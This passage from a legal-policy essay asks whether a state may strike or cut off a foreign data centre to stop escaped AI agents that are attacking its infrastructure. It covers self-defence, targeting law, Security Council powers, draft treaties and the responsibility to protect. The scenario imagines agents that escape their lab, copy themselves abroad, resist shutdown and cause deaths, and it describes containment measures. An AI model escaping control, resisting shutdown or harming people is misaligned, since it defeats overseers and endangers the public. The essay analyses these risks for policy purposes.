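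The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the water used against the fires did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones" so that one can fail without the others. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain at the same time. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

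Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, as Mint's *Decoded* reports. It also said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The attack therefore permanently destroyed data stored in one place but only interrupted services that had copies elsewhere.

A Russian strike on Kyiv on 23 September destroyed a data centre of the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's article for Scientific American, which Interfax-Ukraine republished. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* observes that data is relatively easy to move but data centres cannot be moved. An AI that had copied itself abroad would have the same protection against a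 strike.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after an escape in which a capable system still depends on identifiable machines and has no backup. B's argument for a strike is strongest in that period. B can't be certain that no inactive copies exist outside A, but the law should not require certainty, since nobody could prove this. B should at least ask the laboratory what data left the building, and ask cloud companies abroad to look for signs of the agents.

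If B finds copies already running in a third country and able to continue the attack, bombing A would achieve nothing and fail the necessity test. The case is harder if the copies are inactive, because a strike might give B a few weeks to secure its grid before anything restarts them. If the strike saves patients in that time, B can fairly call it necessary, since self-defence allows B to stop an attack without having to show that it can eradicate the AI.

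A strike also would not remove code that the agents have already placed in B's systems. If malware in B's dams can run without instructions from A, B has to find it there. Destroying the data centre and its logs could make that harder.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by how the AI behaves. An incident is adversarial if the system intentionally works against human control, and accidental if control fails for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. "Accidental" has a different meaning in the law of self-defence. Even though nobody in A intended the blackout, the incident is adversarial in Gruetzemacher's sense if the agents actively resist a shutdown.

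He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic interruptions prepared in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They separate the systems, give people time to investigate and are easy to reset. He recommends deliberate escalation for adversaries, with each measure staying in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. He calls stopping the incident "containment" and removing the AI "threat neutralization", and warns that if authorities lift containment before they finish neutralizing the threat, they will face the same threat again.

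This distinction should affect what B may do. If the agents are caught in a runaway interaction, an hour without power or network access may end the attack, and destroying the building would be excessive. If they are resisting control, an hour's interruption may only delay them. B can't verify anything with a missile, so somebody has to examine the machines afterwards. Unless B sends troops, it will need A to examine them or admit engineers who can, even if the strike succeeds.

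Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 covers monitoring, isolating systems and other local measures, up to shutting down a single facility.
- Class 1 includes closing computing clusters or whole cloud regions, and breaking up networks.
- Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. He expects it to disrupt medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people, and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future.

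These classes rank responses by how disruptive they are, not by legality. Shutting down one data centre is in Class 0, but it would gravely breach A's rights if B did it with a missile. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside, but acknowledges that responding to an AI that has spread may require either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". He thinks an incident is unlikely to require closing just two or three data centres, because an AI that has left one building has probably spread much further. If he is right, a strike on one building will usually either contain the AI or achieve almost nothing, and B could not justify a campaign that added one site after another.

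B could hardly ever justify imposing a Class 2 shutdown on A, because it would probably kill far more people in A than the agents had killed in B. The purpose-based test does not rule it out in theory, since the ICJ declined in 1996 to rule out even nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. But the threat would have to be far greater than the one at stage 3.

### Power, network or building

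If the agents are still in one place, B or A could cut the building's network links, cut its power or destroy it.

| Measure | What it stops | Speed | Reversibility | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting network links | Attacks over those links, though the agents keep running | Minutes, if someone controls every link | Easy to reconnect, unless B destroys equipment | Other customers lose access |
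| Cutting power | All computing in the building, once backup power ends | Minutes to days, depending on batteries and generators | Easy if A uses a switch, slow if B destroys transformers | Other customers, and anyone on the same line |
| Destroying the building | All computing there | Immediate on impact, after time to prepare | None | Possible deaths, and permanent loss of other people's data |

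Cutting the network links does the least harm and preserves the evidence, but the agents may have a connection that nobody knows about, or may finish preparing an attack and wait for the links to return. Cutting the power avoids both problems while the power is off, but the agents' files remain on the disks. Data centres also have backup generators, so whoever cuts the grid line has to stop those too.

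B can shut down a site without destroying the servers by attacking its electrical and cooling equipment, which Mint points out the site can't run without. That would spare most of the stored data, but the site could be down for months, because transformers and cooling systems can take that long to replace, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. A could switch the power off itself and restore it the next day.

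Under the necessity test, cutting network links is therefore preferable to cutting power, and cutting power is preferable to destroying the building. For all three, using A's engineers is preferable to using B's aircraft. B could justify destroying the building at the outset only if milder measures, including a remote shutdown, were likely to fail, for instance because the agents controlled the generators and had network links that A could not find.

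### When a data centre becomes a military objective

Once B bombs A without A's consent, the two states are in an international armed conflict. According to Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes, any hostilities between states are enough, and the law of armed conflict then binds the aggressor and the victim equally. An attacker may target only military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object.

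Under the accepted definition, from the 1977 *Additional Protocol I* to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, stresses that civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions. A data centre meets the first if it processes an army's intelligence, but not if the army merely has a contract to use it and does not do so. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

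Iran said that the AWS sites supported American military and intelligence work. According to Lawfare, it claimed that the American military used them to analyse intelligence and simulate wars. But Just Security reports that Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres", which an attacker must do before striking. No public evidence showed that any army was using these particular buildings. The United States normally requires its military cloud data to stay on American territory or on Defense Department premises.

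Lawyers were mostly critical. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the strikes likely war crimes. In Euronews (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin said the targeted centre was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. The Iranian news agency Mehr accepted that not every data centre is a lawful target, but called Iran's strikes legitimate because the centres had supported American operations. Just Security declined to give a final verdict because too few facts were public. That is the most defensible position, although the rule on doubt does not help Iran.

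Belligerents have since attacked more data centres. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two on 5 March, and in October Ukrainian drones struck three belonging to the Russian company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation. These attacks show that a data centre is now a realistic target, but they all took place in wars between states, and none was an attempt to stop an AI that its operators had lost control of.

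### Hospitals and banks in the same building

Sharing a building with civilians does not protect an army's servers. On the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective if part of it meets the definition. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that military use of commercial clouds therefore makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target.

The attacker must then compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. This test is also called proportionality, but it applies to each attack. Proportionality in self-defence concerns the whole operation, so an attack can pass one test and fail the other.

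States disagree about which civilian damage to count. The United States and Israel would not count damage to civilian servers inside the building, because they treat the building as a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, would count it. Just Security explains that under both views the attacker must consider foreseeable indirect harm such as injury or death. This includes the deaths of patients if a hospital loses its systems, but not a bank customer's inconvenience unless it leads to something like severe hunger.

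The Red Cross view better suits the data centre in A, where the laboratory may be one customer among thousands. On either view, B would struggle to estimate the harm, because operators rarely publish which services run where. B must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a narrower method, and should warn the staff to leave if circumstances allow, although the agents might also read the warning.

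Erasing data may be subject to fewer rules than bombing. Lawfare's *Big Data and the Law of War* explains that data is not an "object" under the Tallinn Manual, so an operation that deletes data without physical consequences would not be covered by the rules on targeting. A growing number of states and experts disagree. They have a good point, since a hospital that has lost its patient records may be little better off than one that has lost its computers.

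### An AI that belongs to no side

The definition of a military objective presupposes military action, but the laboratory's agents serve no army. According to Just Security's analysis, a target must serve the military. On that reading, the data centre is a civilian object however much harm the agents do, and B could not lawfully bomb it even with a valid claim of self-defence. Roscini notes that self-defence may exceptionally allow a state to target a civilian object if this is essential to stop an attack, but that the law of armed conflict still forbids the strike.

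B could reply that the Protocol does not say whose military action counts, and that if the agents' attack is grave enough to be an armed attack under Article 51, it would be strange to call the machines that carry it out civilian. This argument has some merit, and a court that accepted that the agents had carried out an armed attack might also accept that the machines were not civilian. But B would again be relying on new law. Article 51 and the Protocol have different purposes, and the ban on attacking civilian objects would be much weaker if a dangerous factory could lose its protection without any connection to a war.

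If A's army runs its own systems in the same building, however, the site might be a military objective in the conflict that B's strike has started. That would be a perverse basis for the attack, because B wants to stop the agents and has no quarrel with A's army. B would also have to show that weakening A's army gave it a definite military advantage, which is difficult if the two states were at peace until B attacked. At stage 4, by contrast, the agents might take over A's missiles. Missiles are military objectives by nature, and B would gain an obvious military advantage by destroying any that the agents were about to fire.

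A's consent would remove most of the problem. If A's government asked B to destroy an evacuated data centre, the two states would not be fighting each other, so the law on targeting would probably not apply. The operation would be more like demolishing a dangerous building, and A's own law and human rights law would protect the people nearby.

A can also reduce the danger in advance. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) starts from the premise that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a war. This gives A a reason to make laboratories run their most capable agents in separate buildings that have their own power lines and serve no hospitals or banks. A could then switch off the building without endangering patients, and B would find it much harder to argue that bombing it was necessary.

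## Could the Security Council or a treaty authorise the intervention?

The Security Council could spare B most of the disputes over self-defence, because it may authorise force without finding that anyone attacked B or that A broke the law. But any permanent member can veto the resolution, and the permanent members include the two countries with the leading AI laboratories. States might avoid a veto by agreeing in advance, by treaty, on what the others may do if one of them loses control of an AI.

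### What the Council may order

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can order enforcement once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can order measures without armed force under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. Members must carry out its decisions. A cannot object that the matter is domestic, because Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

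A "threat to the peace" is the broadest of the three findings. In *Tadić* (1995), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it more a political concept than a legal one, but held that the Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles. The Council could therefore call the blackout at stage 2 a threat to the peace without deciding whose act it was. It could also cite the risk that B will bomb A, which is a more familiar kind of threat.

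Article 41 dates from 1945 but suits an escaped AI well. The measures it lists include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could order A to cut the power to the data centre and admit inspectors, and require every other state to block traffic from the building. *Tadić* confirmed that the list is not exhaustive, so the Council could probably also authorise B to disable the agents remotely. B would then not need to justify the operation as a countermeasure or plead necessity.

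The Council would have to authorise an air strike under Article 42. Under the Charter, members were meant to place troops at the Council's disposal, but states never concluded the necessary agreements. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did in Resolution 678 (1990), which allowed them to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait from Iraq. The Kuwait crisis also shows how fast the Council can move when it agrees. It condemned the invasion on the day it happened and imposed sanctions four days later, but it took almost four months to authorise force. At stage 3, B could hope for an order under Article 41 in time, but it could not count on a mandate for a strike.

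### How far "threat to the peace" has stretched

In 2004, after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council adopted Resolution 1540. It determined that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace, and it required all states to prohibit private actors from making or acquiring such weapons. The resolution addressed a general danger rather than a particular crisis or culprit. Some states, including Pakistan, objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world, but the vote was unanimous. The Council could similarly require every state to regulate its AI laboratories and report escapes. However, Resolution 1540 is not a precedent for a strike by B, and Britain assured other members at the time that the resolution did not authorise enforcement action against anyone.

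Resolution 2177 (2014) is closer to the example because no person was behind the threat. The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, and about 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. The Council mainly called on states to send aid and lift travel restrictions. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose anything on the affected countries, whose presidents had asked for help. It also stressed that the outbreak could cause unrest in countries that had recently been at war, so the resolution does not establish that every cross-border disaster is a threat to the peace.

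These resolutions make a finding under Article 39 about an escaped AI easy to justify, though they don't make one likely. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and notes that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. That describes the Council's habits well, but the Council has also treated Ebola as a threat to the peace, although the outbreak wasn't attributable to any actor. Using force against a state that had merely suffered an accident would be new.

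### The Council's record on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts. It first devoted a meeting to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people could use for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

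dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the meeting that misuse of AI and loss of control over it were serious enough for the Council to consider. He proposed common standards for testing models for both risks, and narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share warnings. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. These measures would help B establish what had happened at stage 2, but the reported proposals did not cover what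 B may do if A cannot stop the agents.

A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security has since met for the first time, on 18 November, and six days later the Council held an open debate on technological change and conflict (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Latvia, which presided in November, had said beforehand that the Council does not intend to write global rules for AI and leaves that task to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). That division of work is reasonable and does not prevent the Council from acting in an emergency. But the Council has not yet treated any AI incident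 as a threat to the peace, so B would be asking it to do so for the first time in the middle of a crisis.

### The veto

A resolution under Chapter VII needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the resolution. A party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement. If A were the United States or China, it could therefore veto a resolution against itself.

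Both governments have given some indication of how they would vote. At the September briefing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI must not "drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). In the November debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). Fu was speaking generally, but China could make the same objection to a remote shutdown by an American ally.

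Neither government would necessarily block every resolution. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes Kratsios rejecting a "global regulator", and an order to switch off one building in a third country would not create one. The United States might sponsor such an order if the agents were attacking American hospitals. A veto is least likely if A has no powerful protector and both governments fear the agents. It is most likely if A is one of those two states, is allied with one of them, or hosts a data centre belonging to one of their companies.

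Permanent members also use the veto on much smaller matters than an air strike. On 17 September 2026, six days before the briefing, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, which eleven members supported (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). In November 2024 the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, which all fourteen other members supported (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Demanding Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza*). If permanent members cannot agree to keep an existing panel of experts, B should not assume they would agree to send inspectors to A.

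### The General Assembly and regional bodies

*Uniting for Peace*, a resolution the General Assembly adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Nine Council members or a majority of the UN's members can call the session, and no state can veto it. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it may recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat to the peace. It therefore could not recommend a strike at stage 3, when the larger attack has not yet happened. Stage 2 would qualify only if the Assembly called the blackout a breach of the peace, a finding the Council has usually reserved for wars between states.

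A recommendation also does not bind A. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the ICJ upheld the Assembly's power to recommend measures and to organise peacekeeping with the host's consent, as it had done in Egypt in 1956, but reserved coercive action for the Council. The better view is that the Assembly cannot give B a right that the Charter leaves to the Council, though some lawyers think that a recommendation of force can make it lawful. The Assembly could still urge A to admit inspectors, recommend trade restrictions that states may already lawfully impose, and put together a team of engineers for A to invite.

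Even that would require two-thirds of the members voting. In November 2026 an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian text on AI governance that left out military uses, according to the newspaper Kommersant. That is 58 per cent of the votes for or against, short of two-thirds. A proposal to act against a particular state would be more divisive, although forty deaths might persuade more states to support it.

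Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, sent troops to Liberia in 1990 without authorisation, and the Council later commended its efforts. Some lawyers infer that the Council can approve an intervention afterwards. B could not rely on that approval, because a permanent member that vetoed permission in advance could also veto approval later. A regional body can lawfully help A with A's consent, or coordinate sanctions that its members could impose individually. It also needs to have A as a member, and A may be on another continent.

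### Consent in advance

A could instead consent by treaty before anything goes wrong. States already agree in advance to host foreign bases and inspectors. The difficult case is a treaty that lets others use force later over the objections of the government then in power.

In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), part of the settlement that made Cyprus independent, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. If Cyprus breached the treaty, they had to consult each other, and if they could not act together, each reserved the right "to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president. Britain declined to intervene jointly, and Turkey invaded five days later, relying on the treaty. The coup collapsed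 within days, but in August Turkey launched a second offensive that left it in control of more than a third of the island, where it still has troops.

Lawyers have argued ever since about whether "action" included force. Cyprus said that it did not, and that even if it did, the treaty could not override the Charter. On the day of the invasion, the Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not rule on the treaty. Even on Turkey's reading, the treaty allowed action only to restore the constitution, which is hard to reconcile with the second offensive. The clause did not define the permitted measures or set an end date, and it let a neighbour with its own stake in the outcome decide when to act. An AI treaty with the same flaws could leave B's soldiers in A's data centres long after the agents were gone.

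Article 4(h) of the African Union's *Constitutive Act* (2000) gives the Union, rather than individual neighbours, a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides whether to intervene. A's accident would not qualify, because these crimes require human perpetrators.

The Union has been reluctant to use this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was growing, and threatened to recommend using Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi said it would treat the troops as invaders, and the heads of state decided not to send them. They may have wanted to avoid a war, but they were also reluctant to act on consent that Burundi had given fifteen years earlier and no longer stood by. It is also disputed whether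 the Union could have acted without the Security Council, given Article 53.

Advance consent is therefore strongest when A's government cannot be reached and weakest when it says no. At stage 4, a treaty that allowed B's engineers to cut the power to a named site would resolve much of the legal question, because nobody with authority in A would be objecting. At stage 3, A's government is working and opposes B. A might breach the treaty by refusing, but B could respond to that breach only with measures short of force. It is hard to call B's bombing of A consensual when A's current government objects, even if an earlier one signed the treaty. Some lawyers would disagree and hold A to its signature until the treaty ends. This would make promises more reliable, but it would also let a weak state permanently sign away its protection from force.

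### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

The best-known proposal to enforce AI rules by bombing came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he argued that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large chip cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

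Some readers accused him of inciting violence. He replied that he meant predictable enforcement by states, which any country could avoid by complying, not attacks by individuals or the first use of nuclear weapons. His reply is fair, since every law ultimately relies on force, but it doesn't address the objection that countries which never joined the agreement have no duty to comply with it.

A more serious objection is that bombing a nuclear power might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear war would leave survivors and superhuman AI would not. His reply holds if he is right about the danger, but a government that thinks its AI is safe would see the bombing as an unprovoked attack and might retaliate. He could answer that states should announce the policy early so that nobody tests it, which is also how nuclear deterrence works. But deterrence would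 fail against a government that did not believe the threat, or that thought losing the AI race was worse than being bombed.

### The draft agreement's Protective Actions

MIRI researchers turned the idea into treaty language in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and research and monitor large groups of chips. Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target need not be a party to the agreement.

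Some of the underlying limits are low. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of its estimate for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. It also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A violation would permit action only if the activity also aims at superintelligence, but the state that wants to act would make that judgment first.

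The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The draft forbids permanent occupation and using such actions as a pretext for regime change or seizing resources. These safeguards are much better than those in the Cyprus treaty.

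The review is weaker, because an Executive Council examines each action only afterwards and its initial members are the United States and China. The Council could call for sanctions against a party that had abused Article XII, but it would probably struggle to condemn either founder. The duty to limit harm to civilians applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the law of armed conflict.

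Article XII also might not cover the example. If A's laboratory had trained its agents within the agreed limits and then lost control of them, B would have no right to act under the article, even after forty deaths.

### Would Article XII be valid?

The draft agreement bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the Charter and states that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. But its Article XII requires the dangerous activity to be imminent, not an armed attack. That comes close to preventive force, which few states accept, and the parties to a treaty cannot amend the Charter among themselves.

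The precedents in the drafters' notes do not give the coalition a legal basis to intervene. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states sometimes sabotage or bomb weapons programmes, but the legality of Desert Fox and the strikes on Iran is disputed. The drafters also cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, but the Security Council imposed those under powers that the coalition would not have.

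Article XII fails for countries outside the agreement because, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. An outsider cannot act "in violation of" an agreement it never joined, and the parties' promise not to treat a strike as aggression does not bind the state they bomb. The same problem arises for a state that leaves. The draft requires it to give twelve months' notice and surrender its AI chips, and keeps it exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. A treaty can impose some duties that outlast withdrawal, but a state that has left and objects to a strike is not consenting to it.

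Article XII would be easier to defend between parties if it relied on advance consent instead of self-defence. Even then, Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention goes further and voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, and Article 44 does not allow states to save the rest by removing the offending clause. If the ban on force is such a norm and Article XII permits breaches of it, the chip monitoring and research limits would be void along with the permission for airstrikes. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII to allow only force that is already lawful. The agreement would survive, but Article XII would then add almost nothing to the parties' right to use force.

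The drafters answer that deterrence is essential to the agreement because some governments may wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. They add that writing the rules down makes abuse less likely, and that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. These are good reasons to discuss enforcement openly, but they do not make enforcement lawful.

A different design would avoid most of these problems. The agreement could require its Executive Council to refer violations to the Security Council, which would make any decision on force. The United States and China, whose vetoes matter most for AI, would be less likely to use them because they would already be leading the coalition, although France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still block a resolution. The Security Council could also extend the main duties to states outside the agreement, as it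 did with Resolution 1540. For accidents like A's, the parties could separately consent to limited help, such as engineers who may cut the power to a listed data centre if its government cannot be reached.

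## Does the responsibility to protect cover an AI disaster?

In 2005, the members of the United Nations accepted the responsibility to protect (R2P), the principle that each state must protect its populations from mass atrocities and that other states may act through the Security Council if that state fails. Governments that endorsed R2P may find it harder to defend doing nothing, though it gives the Council no new powers. An AI accident is not an atrocity, so B would have to show either that R2P extends to disasters or that A's response to the disaster was a crime.

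### From catastrophes to four crimes

The principle comes from *The Responsibility to Protect*, a December 2001 report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty that all twelve commissioners agreed on. Canada and a group of foundations had announced the commission a year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN Security Council's permission. Its co-chair Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, describes the debate at the time in *The Responsibility to Protect in Environmental Emergencies* (2009). Advocates of a "right of humanitarian intervention", mostly in the global North, faced critics, mostly in the global South, who saw any such right as an assault on sovereignty. The commission tried to bridge this divide by speaking instead of a responsibility, which falls first on each state and passes to others only if that state is unable or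 unwilling to meet it.

The commission's proposal would have covered some disasters. Its list of situations that might justify force included "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" in which many people are dying or may die and the state cannot or will not cope or call for help. A blackout caused by AI is not natural, but the reasoning would easily extend to it, because the commission was concerned with large-scale loss of life even when it resulted from a state's neglect or inability to act.

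States adopted a narrower principle at the 2005 World Summit, in a General Assembly resolution passed by consensus (Sulyok, *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, 2014). Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for protecting its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1*, 2005). In paragraph 139, states said they were prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people from these crimes. They left out natural catastrophes and the commission's criteria for deciding when force is justified. The resolution is not a treaty, and it does not oblige the Council to act.

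A government can be "manifestly failing" because it is too weak to stop the crimes, and the perpetrators need not be officials. So if terrorists used AI to kill civilians in A on a large scale, the principle could apply even if A's government was fighting them. The principle does not cover AI agents that nobody ordered to attack, because only humans can commit these crimes. The African Union's right to intervene has the same limit.

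### Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and sent a tidal surge through the Irrawaddy delta. According to Evans, it directly killed more than 130,000 people and left scores of thousands more at risk from disease, starvation and exposure. The junta accepted some supplies but kept out most foreign aid workers, largely by withholding visas. On 10 May it held a referendum on a new constitution, postponing the vote only in the worst-hit areas. American and French naval ships loaded with aid waited off the coast but never got permission to land it.

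Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, had long campaigned for a right of humanitarian intervention. Within a week of the cyclone he argued that the Council should invoke R2P and pass a resolution that "authorises the delivery and imposes this on the Burmese government". China, Russia, Vietnam, Indonesia and South Africa, then all on the Council, resisted even discussing it there. They considered the cyclone a humanitarian problem, not a threat to international peace. A Chinese diplomat reportedly asked why the Council should take up a cyclone when it had not taken up the heatwave that killed thousands in France in 2003.

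Some governments that wanted the aid to get through also opposed Kouchner. Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, John Sawers, pointed out that the 2005 text did not cover natural disasters. Evans says the reaction was hostile partly because a threat might have ended whatever cooperation the generals were still willing to offer. The more important reason, he says, was that Kouchner's position confirmed the fear that R2P would become a licence for military intervention on all sorts of humanitarian grounds.

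Foreign aid workers gained access through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs. On 19 May, ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed that it would coordinate the foreign aid. Four days later the junta's leader, Than Shwe, told the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, that he would admit aid workers of any nationality. ASEAN, the United Nations and Myanmar's government then jointly supervised the relief effort. Evans believes that this aid, along with the work of local groups, foreign organisations already in the country and the army, prevented the second wave of deaths that many had feared.

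The junta already feared an invasion, and foreign warships off the coast can't have reassured it, though Kouchner's threat may have made ASEAN's offer look attractive. ASEAN had an advantage over France because the generals did not suspect it of wanting to overthrow them. If A and B are rivals, B may do better to send its offer of engineers through a neutral country or a regional organisation that A trusts.

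Ban rejected Kouchner's reading in his January 2009 report on implementing R2P. He wrote that the principle applied only to the four crimes until states decided otherwise, and warned that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would "stretch the concept beyond recognition or operational utility". An escaped AI would have fitted easily into that list of excluded cases.

### When refusing help becomes a crime

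Evans agreed with Ban, even though his own commission had included natural catastrophes. He feared that a principle meant to protect everybody from everything would end up protecting nobody. But he also made the strongest argument for applying R2P after some disasters, which is that the government's response can itself be an atrocity.

If the junta had gone on refusing help that was ready to be delivered, and survivors had begun to die in large numbers, its refusal might have been a crime against humanity. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, these crimes include inhumane acts that intentionally cause great suffering, and extermination, which can consist of depriving people of food and medicine. Intent would be difficult to establish, since the generals may have been indifferent to the deaths without wanting them. Evans answers that the Statute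 also treats people as intending a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He thinks this is broad enough to cover recklessness. Rebecca Barber, in her 2009 case study of Nargis, also considers whether a government that obstructs disaster relief could be committing crimes against humanity.

Evans is right that a government that lets people starve on purpose should not escape blame because a cyclone destroyed their food. However, his reading of intent conflicts with a decision that judges of the International Criminal Court made in the *Bemba* case in June 2009, three months after he made the argument. They held that recklessness is not enough, and that the accused must know that the consequence will almost certainly follow. A general who reads daily reports of survivors dying and still turns the aid away might meet that standard, but one who wrongly believes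 that the army can cope would not.

Evans also doesn't address the requirement that the acts form part of an attack on a civilian population. Under the Rome Statute, the attack must have a state's or organisation's policy behind it. Under the Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which help judges interpret the Statute, a deliberate failure to act can carry out such a policy in exceptional circumstances, but judges cannot infer the policy from inaction alone. A junta that keeps foreigners out because it fears losing power is callous, but it is not obviously attacking its people. The argument therefore applies to few disasters. Evans concludes that Nargis was not an R2P case in the end, because the generals began to cooperate.

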